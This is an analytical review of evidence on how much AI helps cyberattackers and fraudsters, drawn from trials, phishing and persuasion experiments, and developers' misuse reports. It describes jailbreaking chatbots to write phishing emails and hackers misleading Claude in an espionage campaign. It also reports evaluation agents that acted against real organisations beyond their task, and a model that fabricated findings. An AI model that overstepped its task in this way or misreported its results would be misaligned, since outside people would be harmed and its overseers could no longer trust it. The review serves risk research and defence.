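AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards turned off, so users of the public versions would get less help, though that protection may not last. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on shorter tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. Those tasks don't test attacks on whole networks, but if open-weight models catch up as quickly there, attackers could soon have similar abilities without needing a jailbreak.

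### What a model adds to a human attacker

A cyber range measures what a model can do alone, not its uplift, which is how much it helps people. A professional criminal who can already break into a weak network may mostly save time by using the model, while a beginner may gain a new ability. OpenAI defines its Critical level of cyber capability by what a model can do without human intervention, or when given only a high-level goal, so a model can reach that level before anyone has measured its uplift.

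The strongest public evidence on how AI affects people's ability to carry out cyberattacks is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical skills, attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks.

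On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects on finishing a chain were not statistically significant.

The trial could easily have missed an important effect. Suppose that it had 40 novices in each group and that about half of them succeeded. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups would be:

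1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.22

With a margin of 22 percentage points, an 18-point gain could be real or due to chance. A real gain of that size would matter a great deal if many beginners wanted to try hacking.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the models gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. In the formula for added harm, this uplift could raise the number of attempts (N) as well as the chance that each succeeds, because people who would have given up might keep going.

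Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not significant either. The comparisons also include only people who finished, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. For example, if AI helped weaker participants finish challenges they would otherwise have failed, their slow times would make the group with AI look slower.

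The models also refused to answer some questions from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models' safeguards and their usefulness together, as RAND's earlier study of biological attack plans did.

The results were out of date almost as soon as RAND published them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands and work through a task by itself. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and occasionally stepped in when a process got stuck.

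Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on novices. A beginner might not recognise that a process had got stuck, or might interrupt an attack that was working. The retest also changed both the models and the way they worked, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each. The attempts were not all independent either, because one model saved time and money by using progress that another had left on the target.

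Still, the retest greatly weakens any reassurance from the trial. Once a model can complete an attack alone, a beginner only has to start the program, whereas the volunteers in the laboratory trial had to understand the model's advice and carry it out correctly. The beginner would still have to choose a target, get around any safeguards and avoid being caught, none of which the challenges tested.

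The other studies of people are less informative. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta tested 62 of its employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems. Everyone worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with the model Llama 3 as well. Because of this fixed order, practice could make the model seem more useful than it was, and tiredness could make it seem less so. The two stages also used different challenges, which may not have been equally hard.

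A much larger comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest with 36 challenges on the training platform Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the 120 teams using AI completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than the 958 teams without it. However, teams chose whether to compete with AI, and those that did may have been more skilled or motivated to begin with.

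NeuroGrid and the RAND trial also differ on who benefits. RAND's novices seemed to gain more than its technical participants, although the evidence was weak. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams at NeuroGrid gained a lot and less-skilled teams had weaker results. Both patterns could be real, because experts have little room to improve on an easy task but may be the only people who can notice the AI's mistakes on a hard one. A less-skilled team in a hacking contest may also know far more than a novice in a trial.

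Two smaller studies record in detail how people use AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) collected participants' conversations with AI at a university contest and ran AI agents on the same challenges. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice using an AI hacking tool for almost a year. Researchers can use such records to see where people get stuck, but not to measure how much AI helps on average.

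There is little good evidence on how much AI helps human attackers. There appears to be no public randomised trial in which people used AI agents from 2026, and Help Net Security reports that AISI did not measure help to human attackers on Zero Energy.

### Measuring the damage

Even a good trial of human attackers would measure completed challenges, not harm. The consequences of cyberattacks are easier to count than those of biological attacks, because cyberattacks happen constantly. Researchers could track how many organisations suffer a breach, how long intruders go unnoticed, how much recovery costs, and how quickly defenders fix flaws.

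Working out how much AI contributed is harder. The British intelligence agency GCHQ says the number of "nationally significant" attacks more than doubled in a year, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. AI may have contributed, but so may more active ransomware gangs. Individual cases, such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, don't show what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Researchers also build numerical models, such as the one in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), which combines test scores with expert estimates.

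An experiment with live defenders could help fill the gap. Researchers could randomly give AI to the attackers, the defenders, both or neither, and record how often the attack succeeded and how soon the defenders noticed it. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost more and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. A test against an excellent security team could make a dangerous model look harmless.

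AI could also help defenders enough to cancel some of the attackers' gains. Suppose attackers normally need 10 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a company needs 14 days to repair it, so the company is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the company's to 5 days, the company is still exposed for 4 days. But if the company still takes 14 days, its exposure rises to 13 days. A simulated attack that measures only the attacker's speed would give the same result in both cases.

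Some evidence suggests that defenders are benefiting from AI. An official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* says that models have helped the British government find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. Testing can also help defenders directly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices during the company's tests. Irregular is reporting them to the makers, who can then fix them.

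A flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it, and organisations vary greatly in how quickly they do so. Haigh advised them to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they cannot repair or monitor them. Large, well-funded companies may manage this while small ones do not, so AI could reduce harm to some organisations and increase it for others.

### When a test reaches real systems

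Realistic tests can also endanger people outside them. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AI agents working on a simulated network had also acted against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

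The most serious attempt targeted a public software project, and a person reviewing the project stopped it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the figures are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models reached real organisations during cyber evaluations.

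AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a closed system. It wanted them to be able to download tools and to have the access a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by the intended route, but others went beyond the task even with correct instructions. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

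The incident also provides limited real-world evidence about detection. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on July 28. The team then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run and to require a specific justification for internet access.

Tighter containment makes a test less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the models, unlike a real attacker, could not look anything up or download new tools. This protected outsiders, but it may have made the models look less capable than they are. Evaluators could recover some realism by putting copies of useful tools and websites inside the range and allowing outside connections only to approved addresses.

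## Fraud and persuasion tested on real people

A cyber range can copy a company's machines, but it has no employees for an attacker to deceive. A scam succeeds only if somebody believes it and acts on it, so the victim's response is part of the attack. Researchers can measure that response by sending volunteers a fake scam and recording what they do, provided the volunteers have consented and nobody takes their money. Even so, some of the most careful tests of AI and fraud examine only the model's answer.

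### Twelve requests instead of one

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests for three crimes: romance scams, in which a criminal fakes affection to get money; CEO scams, in which a criminal poses as a chief executive to trick an employee into transferring funds; and identity theft. The researchers wrote versions of each for three kinds of adversary: a person with few technical skills, a person who knows programming or security, and an organised group.

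Each of the nine combinations is a fixed series of twelve requests, two for each of six stages of a fraud. The stages run from planning and researching the target to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. Every series has one version that is openly criminal and another that gives an innocent reason for asking.

Jailbreak tests that send a single request can miss what happens later in a conversation. A model may give little at first and much more when the user asks a follow-up question. Mai and colleagues found during development that paired requests produced more detail and fewer refusals. A long conversation can also lead to a refusal, as when one model refused a request because the earlier ones suggested criminal intent. But the test requests did not change in response to the model's answers, whereas a real criminal would adapt.

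An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales that the researchers had developed with law enforcement experts. Actionability is whether a criminal could use the material directly, and a 4 means that it is ready to use. Information access is whether the answer improves on a web search. A 2 is about as good as basic search results, and a 3 organises the information more efficiently than manual research would. These are the results of 20,088 evaluations on 14 models:

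| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| 4 or higher | 5.6% | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave limited help. That conclusion is fair for ready-made material, but nearly a third of the answers scored at least 3 for information access, so those answers might have saved a criminal some time. The researchers also relied on experts to judge what a web search would find, instead of having people search.

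Answers to innocent-sounding requests averaged 0.86 points higher for actionability than answers to openly criminal ones. Two "uncensored" models, which other developers had trained not to refuse, gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the work, attributes the most helpful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. This seems overstated. The two uncensored models made up about 2 of 31 model settings, so they produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers if each setting had an equal share of the tests.

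The tests covered only text, simple jailbreaks and models from 2025 or earlier. They also graded how much the model helped, not how its output affected victims, so a message the judge considers ready to use might not fool anyone.

A Google DeepMind study suggests that researchers can't safely infer a model's effect on people from the text it writes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and then made decisions that included committing real money. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

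### Phishing emails sent to older volunteers

Phishing means using a deceptive message to get someone to open a harmful link or reveal private information. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with the news agency Reuters to test whether AI models would write phishing emails and whether older people would fall for them.

In the refusal test, six models each received 40 requests. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four each complied with at least 70% of requests in at least one of the four categories tested.

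The emails for the human test came from separate sessions that used similar ways around the safeguards. Carrier Management (2025), which republished the Reuters investigation, explains that reporters generated several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive people. Five chatbots wrote those nine emails.

The 108 volunteers came from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They were unpaid and had consented to a behavioural study on emails, a description that kept the study's purpose vague. A Harvard ethics committee had approved the study. Each volunteer received one to three of the emails, and anyone who clicked a link went straight to a page explaining that the email was part of a study.

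Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 18%. The volunteers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study, but choosing the most persuasive emails probably raised the click rate.

The study had no comparison group that received emails written by people. Reuters offers a loose benchmark from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of test scams to their own employees and fooled the recipient 5.8% of the time. The study's 11% isn't directly comparable because it is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email. Of the 268 emails Heiding and Lermen sent, 12 succeeded, or 4.5%, which is slightly below Proofpoint's figure. Employees and retired people may respond differently, so the lower rate doesn't show that the chatbots' emails were less effective than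 ordinary phishing. But the study provides no evidence that they were more effective.

It also can't rank the chatbots. Meta AI's emails got 8 clicks from 91 messages and ChatGPT's got none from 33. If ChatGPT's emails had a true click rate of 4.5%, a batch of 33 would still get no clicks about one time in five. One unusually appealing offer could also explain a chatbot's higher rate.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an earlier experiment that did include human writers. Emails written entirely by AI drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same share as emails by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person helped the AI, and 12% for a control group of emails. Spear phishing emails are tailored to the recipient, so these rates aren't comparable with those for the older volunteers.

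For an expert, then, the AI added almost nothing to an email's chance of success, though it could save the work of writing each one. The experiment didn't compare the AI's emails with a beginner's.

The study of older volunteers is the clearest case of researchers getting past a chatbot's refusal and then testing its output on people. It stopped at the click, so it did not measure whether clicking would have led to a loss. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told Reuters that he had recently given his card details to a real scammer. His bank blocked the $200 charge.

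### A week of conversation

A romance scam takes much longer than an email scam. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated its trust-building stage. They told volunteers to expect seven days of messages with two people, but one was an AI agent. The human and the AI agent both used techniques from scammers' manuals but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

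Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human partner recommended. They also reported significantly more trust in the AI. The difference in installations is about six people, and part of it may reflect which app people wanted, since one was for puzzles and the other for productivity. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, who have far more practice, might do better.

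The researchers also required participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment can't show how many strangers would have kept replying to either one. Many real targets stop replying early.

### Contests with debaters and fundraisers

The largest comparison of AI with skilled people concerns persuasion in general. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

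The researchers tried hard to find strong human opponents. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited elite debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to research the topics and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers, from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

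| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All of these leads were statistically significant. The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

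The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across conditions, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This is worrying for fraud, since a scammer's claims don't have to be true.

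In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They first talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

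Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The ratio is less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also worked by text, which may not suit people used to speaking to donors.

### Why a donation is better evidence than an opinion

A participant might move a slider on a survey just to please the researchers, because it costs nothing. Giving away money costs the participant at least a little. It is also closer to what a fraudster wants, since he doesn't care what victims think as long as they pay.

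*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that an AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on their actions. In two experiments, AI models asked UK adults to sign real petitions. In the second, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting people to sign.

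With only 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value of roughly −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Still, research on whether AI can persuade people to pay should measure payments directly.

The donation experiment remains a distant proxy for fraud. Participants gave away part of a bonus they had just received, not their savings. They gave it to a real, well-known charity, so the AI didn't have to hide a false identity or explain away warning signs. They were also paid to take part, whereas a scammer has to get and keep a stranger's attention.

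Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to give. This is reassuring about lasting political influence, but less so about fraud, because victims who change their minds a month later have usually lost the money by then.

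### From a click to a loss

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites estimates that online scams and cyber-enabled fraud cost the UK economy about £14.7 billion a year, and that individuals lose nearly £1.3 billion a year to payment fraud and scams. None of these experiments can say how much AI adds to such totals. A simplified formula for a phishing campaign shows how much they leave out:

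money lost = emails sent × share delivered × share clicked × share of clickers who try to pay × share of payments that go through × average payment

Suppose a criminal sends a million emails and filters let 1% through. Of the people who receive one, 4.5% click, and a tenth of those try to pay £200. Banks stop half the payments, so the victims lose about £4,500 in total. The click rate comes from the study of older volunteers, and the other figures are invented.

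Each of the unmeasured steps can matter as much as the click rate. If banks stopped 90% of the payments instead of half, the loss would fall to £900. If AI made every email different and twice as many got past the filters, the loss would double to £9,000, even though no email had become more persuasive. Heiding and Lermen warn of this, because some filters recognise known scam messages. They tracked which links people opened but did not test a mass mailing against a large email provider's filters. Carrier Management quotes a BMO executive who says the bank blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month.

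Filters for AI models are a separate defence, but they may work badly against slow scams. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 invented romance-scam conversations, and none correctly identified any of them. One of the tools, Llama Guard 3, did flag 97.6% of invented tax scams. The early part of a romance scam is friendly conversation, so the tool had little to detect. A bank might still notice an unusual payment at the end.

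Criminals' costs affect how many people they try to deceive, which is N in the formula for added harm. A campaign that brings in £4,500 loses money if labour costs £5,000, but makes a profit if AI cuts that to £500. AI could therefore increase fraud without changing the success rate of each attempt, and an experiment that compares click rates would show no uplift.

AI may not lower costs either. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to write to targets. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said the operations used AI daily, for example to translate messages and draft replies. But insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than using AI models to run whole conversations. That may have changed since, and AI developers' reports of fraud on their services can provide more recent evidence.

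### Deceiving volunteers

These experiments would fail if participants expected a fake scam, because they would look for it. Researchers therefore ask for consent to a vaguely described study and explain the rest in a debriefing afterwards. Gressel and colleagues' ethics board allowed this because it judged the risk no greater than that of everyday online messaging, and because the researchers could not have answered their question without deception.

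The board also required the researchers to protect participants during the week. The researchers screened out people in severe distress, banned links and media from the chats, scanned messages for signs of anxiety or self-harm, and had a person review the conversations twice a day. They were ready to stop a conversation and refer the participant to counselling. Nobody needed this, and the ten people who withdrew cited lack of time or interest.

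Researchers can easily repair some harms, for example by deleting participants' data if they object or letting them reverse a decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants each chose a product with an AI's help, then decided whether to keep it or take cash. They could change that decision after learning which products the AI had been promoting. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video and a text, followed by a compulsory quiz, which is a better check than a page that people can close unread.

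Debriefing participants can't undo what they experienced, however. One of Gressel and colleagues' participants wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Another had described talking to the AI partner as almost addictive. The researchers kept the study to a week partly to limit such attachment. They reported that no harm occurred during the study, but embarrassment or distrust of strangers might appear later.

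False beliefs can also outlast the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell a persuader's accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and a small effect on opinions remained months later. Telling participants they had talked to an AI would not correct its false claims. A thorough debriefing would have to list the errors, which is difficult when every conversation is different.

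Heiding and Lermen describe a page explaining the trick to the 12 volunteers who clicked, but no explanation for the other 96, some of whom may have gone on believing that a fake offer was real. Sending everyone an explanation at the end would be a simple remedy.

Researchers can't justify taking someone's savings, even temporarily, by debriefing them afterward. Akbulut and colleagues state that causing real harm in such an experiment is indefensible, and Gressel and colleagues used an app instead of a payment for the same reason. Protecting participants also limits whom researchers can study. Lonely or distressed people may be especially vulnerable to romance scams, but an ethics board has good reason to exclude them.

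## Misuse found by AI developers on their own services

AI developers can observe frauds that no ethics board would approve as experiments, because some criminals use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the apps as fully human. It also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, for video calls and other tasks Claude couldn't do. Scam workers had told Gressel and colleagues in interviews that forced labour was cheaper than using AI for whole conversations, but this studio, at least, seems to have found AI worth using for most conversations.

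Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from the personas but did not report how much money users lost. Developers' records often contain a lot of detail about what people did with the model and very little about what happened to the victims.

### How a developer investigates misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators work. They find suspicious activity through automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They then review the activity to work out what the user was trying to do and, where possible, who was behind it. Anthropic bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and shares some of the findings with governments, other companies and the public.

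Clues to misuse can come from a developer's filters, outside researchers or the users themselves. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request about a virus, and the company investigated further because the work involved a military institute. In another case, outside researchers told the company about a Russian-speaking user who was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Several people in Iran hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their employers in conversations with Claude.

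The people in these cases had their own goals and often their own staff, equipment and money, whereas a red teamer only pretends to want the harmful result. Many of them tried again when something failed. Their behaviour is therefore direct evidence of what people attempt and how well safeguards work against them. For example, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when each request looked harmless on its own. A red team could find the same weakness, but couldn't establish that anyone was exploiting it.

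However, a real user isn't necessarily an attacker. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biological cases and wrote that it was not claiming they intended harm.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, meaning here the training of a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. Apart from one distillation case, none involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

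The five biological cases all concerned research that could have both peaceful and hostile uses:

| Research | Claude's contribution | Effect of the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Editing, after Anthropic had blocked the original grant application | Blocked the high-risk requests, which the platform's operator then sent to other models |
| Bird flu | Data analysis, study design and editing | Kept the researcher on weaker Claude models |
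| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application in about an hour | None, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Animal venoms | Help with a collection of toxins and software to design new ones | Very little |
| Redesigned toxins | Research help and progress reports | Very little |

Anthropic estimated that Claude gave the bird flu researcher only limited uplift, even though they exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks. All the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic's tests had found that these two models couldn't do expert-level biology. Its investigators also read the exchanges and judged that the help was mainly clerical, consisting of analyzing data and suggesting and designing studies.

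The judgement is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of uplift, because Anthropic could not observe what the researcher would have achieved without Claude. "Clerical" also seems too modest for help with designing studies and prioritising experiments, both of which Anthropic mentions. The researcher seemed to have a real laboratory and probably had access to virus samples. Someone in that position might gain a lot from a little advice, or might not need any.

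Opus 5 probably saved days of writing on the grant application for orthopoxvirus research, but finishing sooner doesn't necessarily lead to faster laboratory work, and the funder might reject the application.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considered adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. This review is more informative than five selected cases because it includes harmless work, but "some" doesn't specify how many efforts had that potential.

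Readers drew different conclusions from these cases. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the biological cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That goes further than Anthropic's own statement about the scientists' intentions. David Stiefel is more cautious in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He thinks people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them, and he considers it settled that some people will try to misuse AI. The fraud and hacking cases clearly support him. The biological cases establish that scientists doing risky research hid who they were to get access to Claude, which is worrying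 even if they weren't making weapons.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

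The hackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work and used software they had built to direct several copies of it at once. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, perhaps four to six in each attack.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as work. In one sequence that Anthropic timed, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If only that time counts, Claude's share would be between 86% and 99%. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that the hardest part had been building the software, which people did.

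Suppose people spent 200 hours building the software, and each attack then took 100 hours of work, 85% of it done by the model. Including the time spent building the software, the model would have done 28% of the work (85 of 300 hours) if the group carried out one attack, and 80% (2,550 of 3,200 hours) if it carried out 30. These hours are invented, but they illustrate why such a system could be more useful to a group with many targets than to someone with only one.

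Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to spend time checking its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several outside researchers criticised Anthropic's evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the company had published no technical traces that defenders could look for, and that the techniques were ordinary and could be detected with existing tools. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately with its partners. This may have protected potential victims, but it left most outsiders unable to check the company's account. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes technical traces for many of its cases.

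Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised a more important problem for estimating uplift. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. The closest Anthropic has come to a baseline is Klein's estimate that the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI.

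Other critics questioned the company's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. A commercial motive is a good reason for independent checks, but it isn't evidence that the attack didn't happen.

Some of the numbers also changed as people repeated them. CyberScoop's article began by saying that Anthropic had claimed breaches at 30 or more organisations, but the company had claimed about 30 targets and only a few breaches. Anthropic also corrected its own statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands in total at the peak of the attack, often several per second.

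### New abilities or faster work

In October 2025, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Criminals were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to be more efficient and make fewer errors. OpenAI's next report, published in February 2026, again described people combining AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

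In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using new malware that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. In February 2026, the group again emphasised productivity. By May, it was describing the use of AI on an "industrial scale". Google had also found an attacker with a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and believed that AI had helped develop the exploit. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but that Google's discovery may have prevented this.

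Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of its recent cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique. It thought the main change was economic, because one person could now direct work that used to require a team. Yet in one case a French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in website software. The activist worked alone, targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

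These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If AI lets one person do something that a team of ten hackers could already do, the ability may be new only to that person. The lone activist's chance of success may have been close to zero without AI. A state-sponsored group with plenty of skilled staff might use AI to attack more targets while succeeding about as often as before. In the formula for added harm, N × a × (p1 − p0), AI could raise p1 − p0 for the activist and mostly raise N for the state group.

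None of the three companies measured p0, the chance of success without AI, so this remains a guess. The reports also cover different periods, and models have improved quickly, as the cyber range results show. OpenAI's 2025 statement is therefore weak evidence about attackers in late 2026.

### What the records leave out

A developer can report only the misuse it detects, so reported misuse can appear to worsen when detection improves. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks, but accept that improved detection may have contributed to the rise.

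It could in principle explain the entire increase. Suppose that in each half of the year, 1,000 lower-risk and 1,000 higher-risk accounts misuse the model. In the first half, the company catches 40% of the lower-risk accounts and 20% of the higher-risk ones. In the second half, it gets better at catching serious misuse:

| | Lower-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk share |
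|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| Second half | 400 | 510 | 56% |

The users in this example haven't changed. In reality, some of the increase may well be genuine, since the kinds of activity that Guru and colleagues saw more often usually happen after an attacker has entered a network. But the 832 accounts can't show how much of it is genuine, partly because Guru and colleagues selected them for having enough detail to classify.

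The company also judges its own product. Guru and colleagues' risk score gives up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, 35 for the model's capacity to help and how the user accessed it, and 30 for actual or potential harm. Claude grades the user's technical sophistication. The score is a reasonable way to decide which accounts to investigate first, but a higher score doesn't establish greater uplift because it doesn't compare the user with someone who has no AI.

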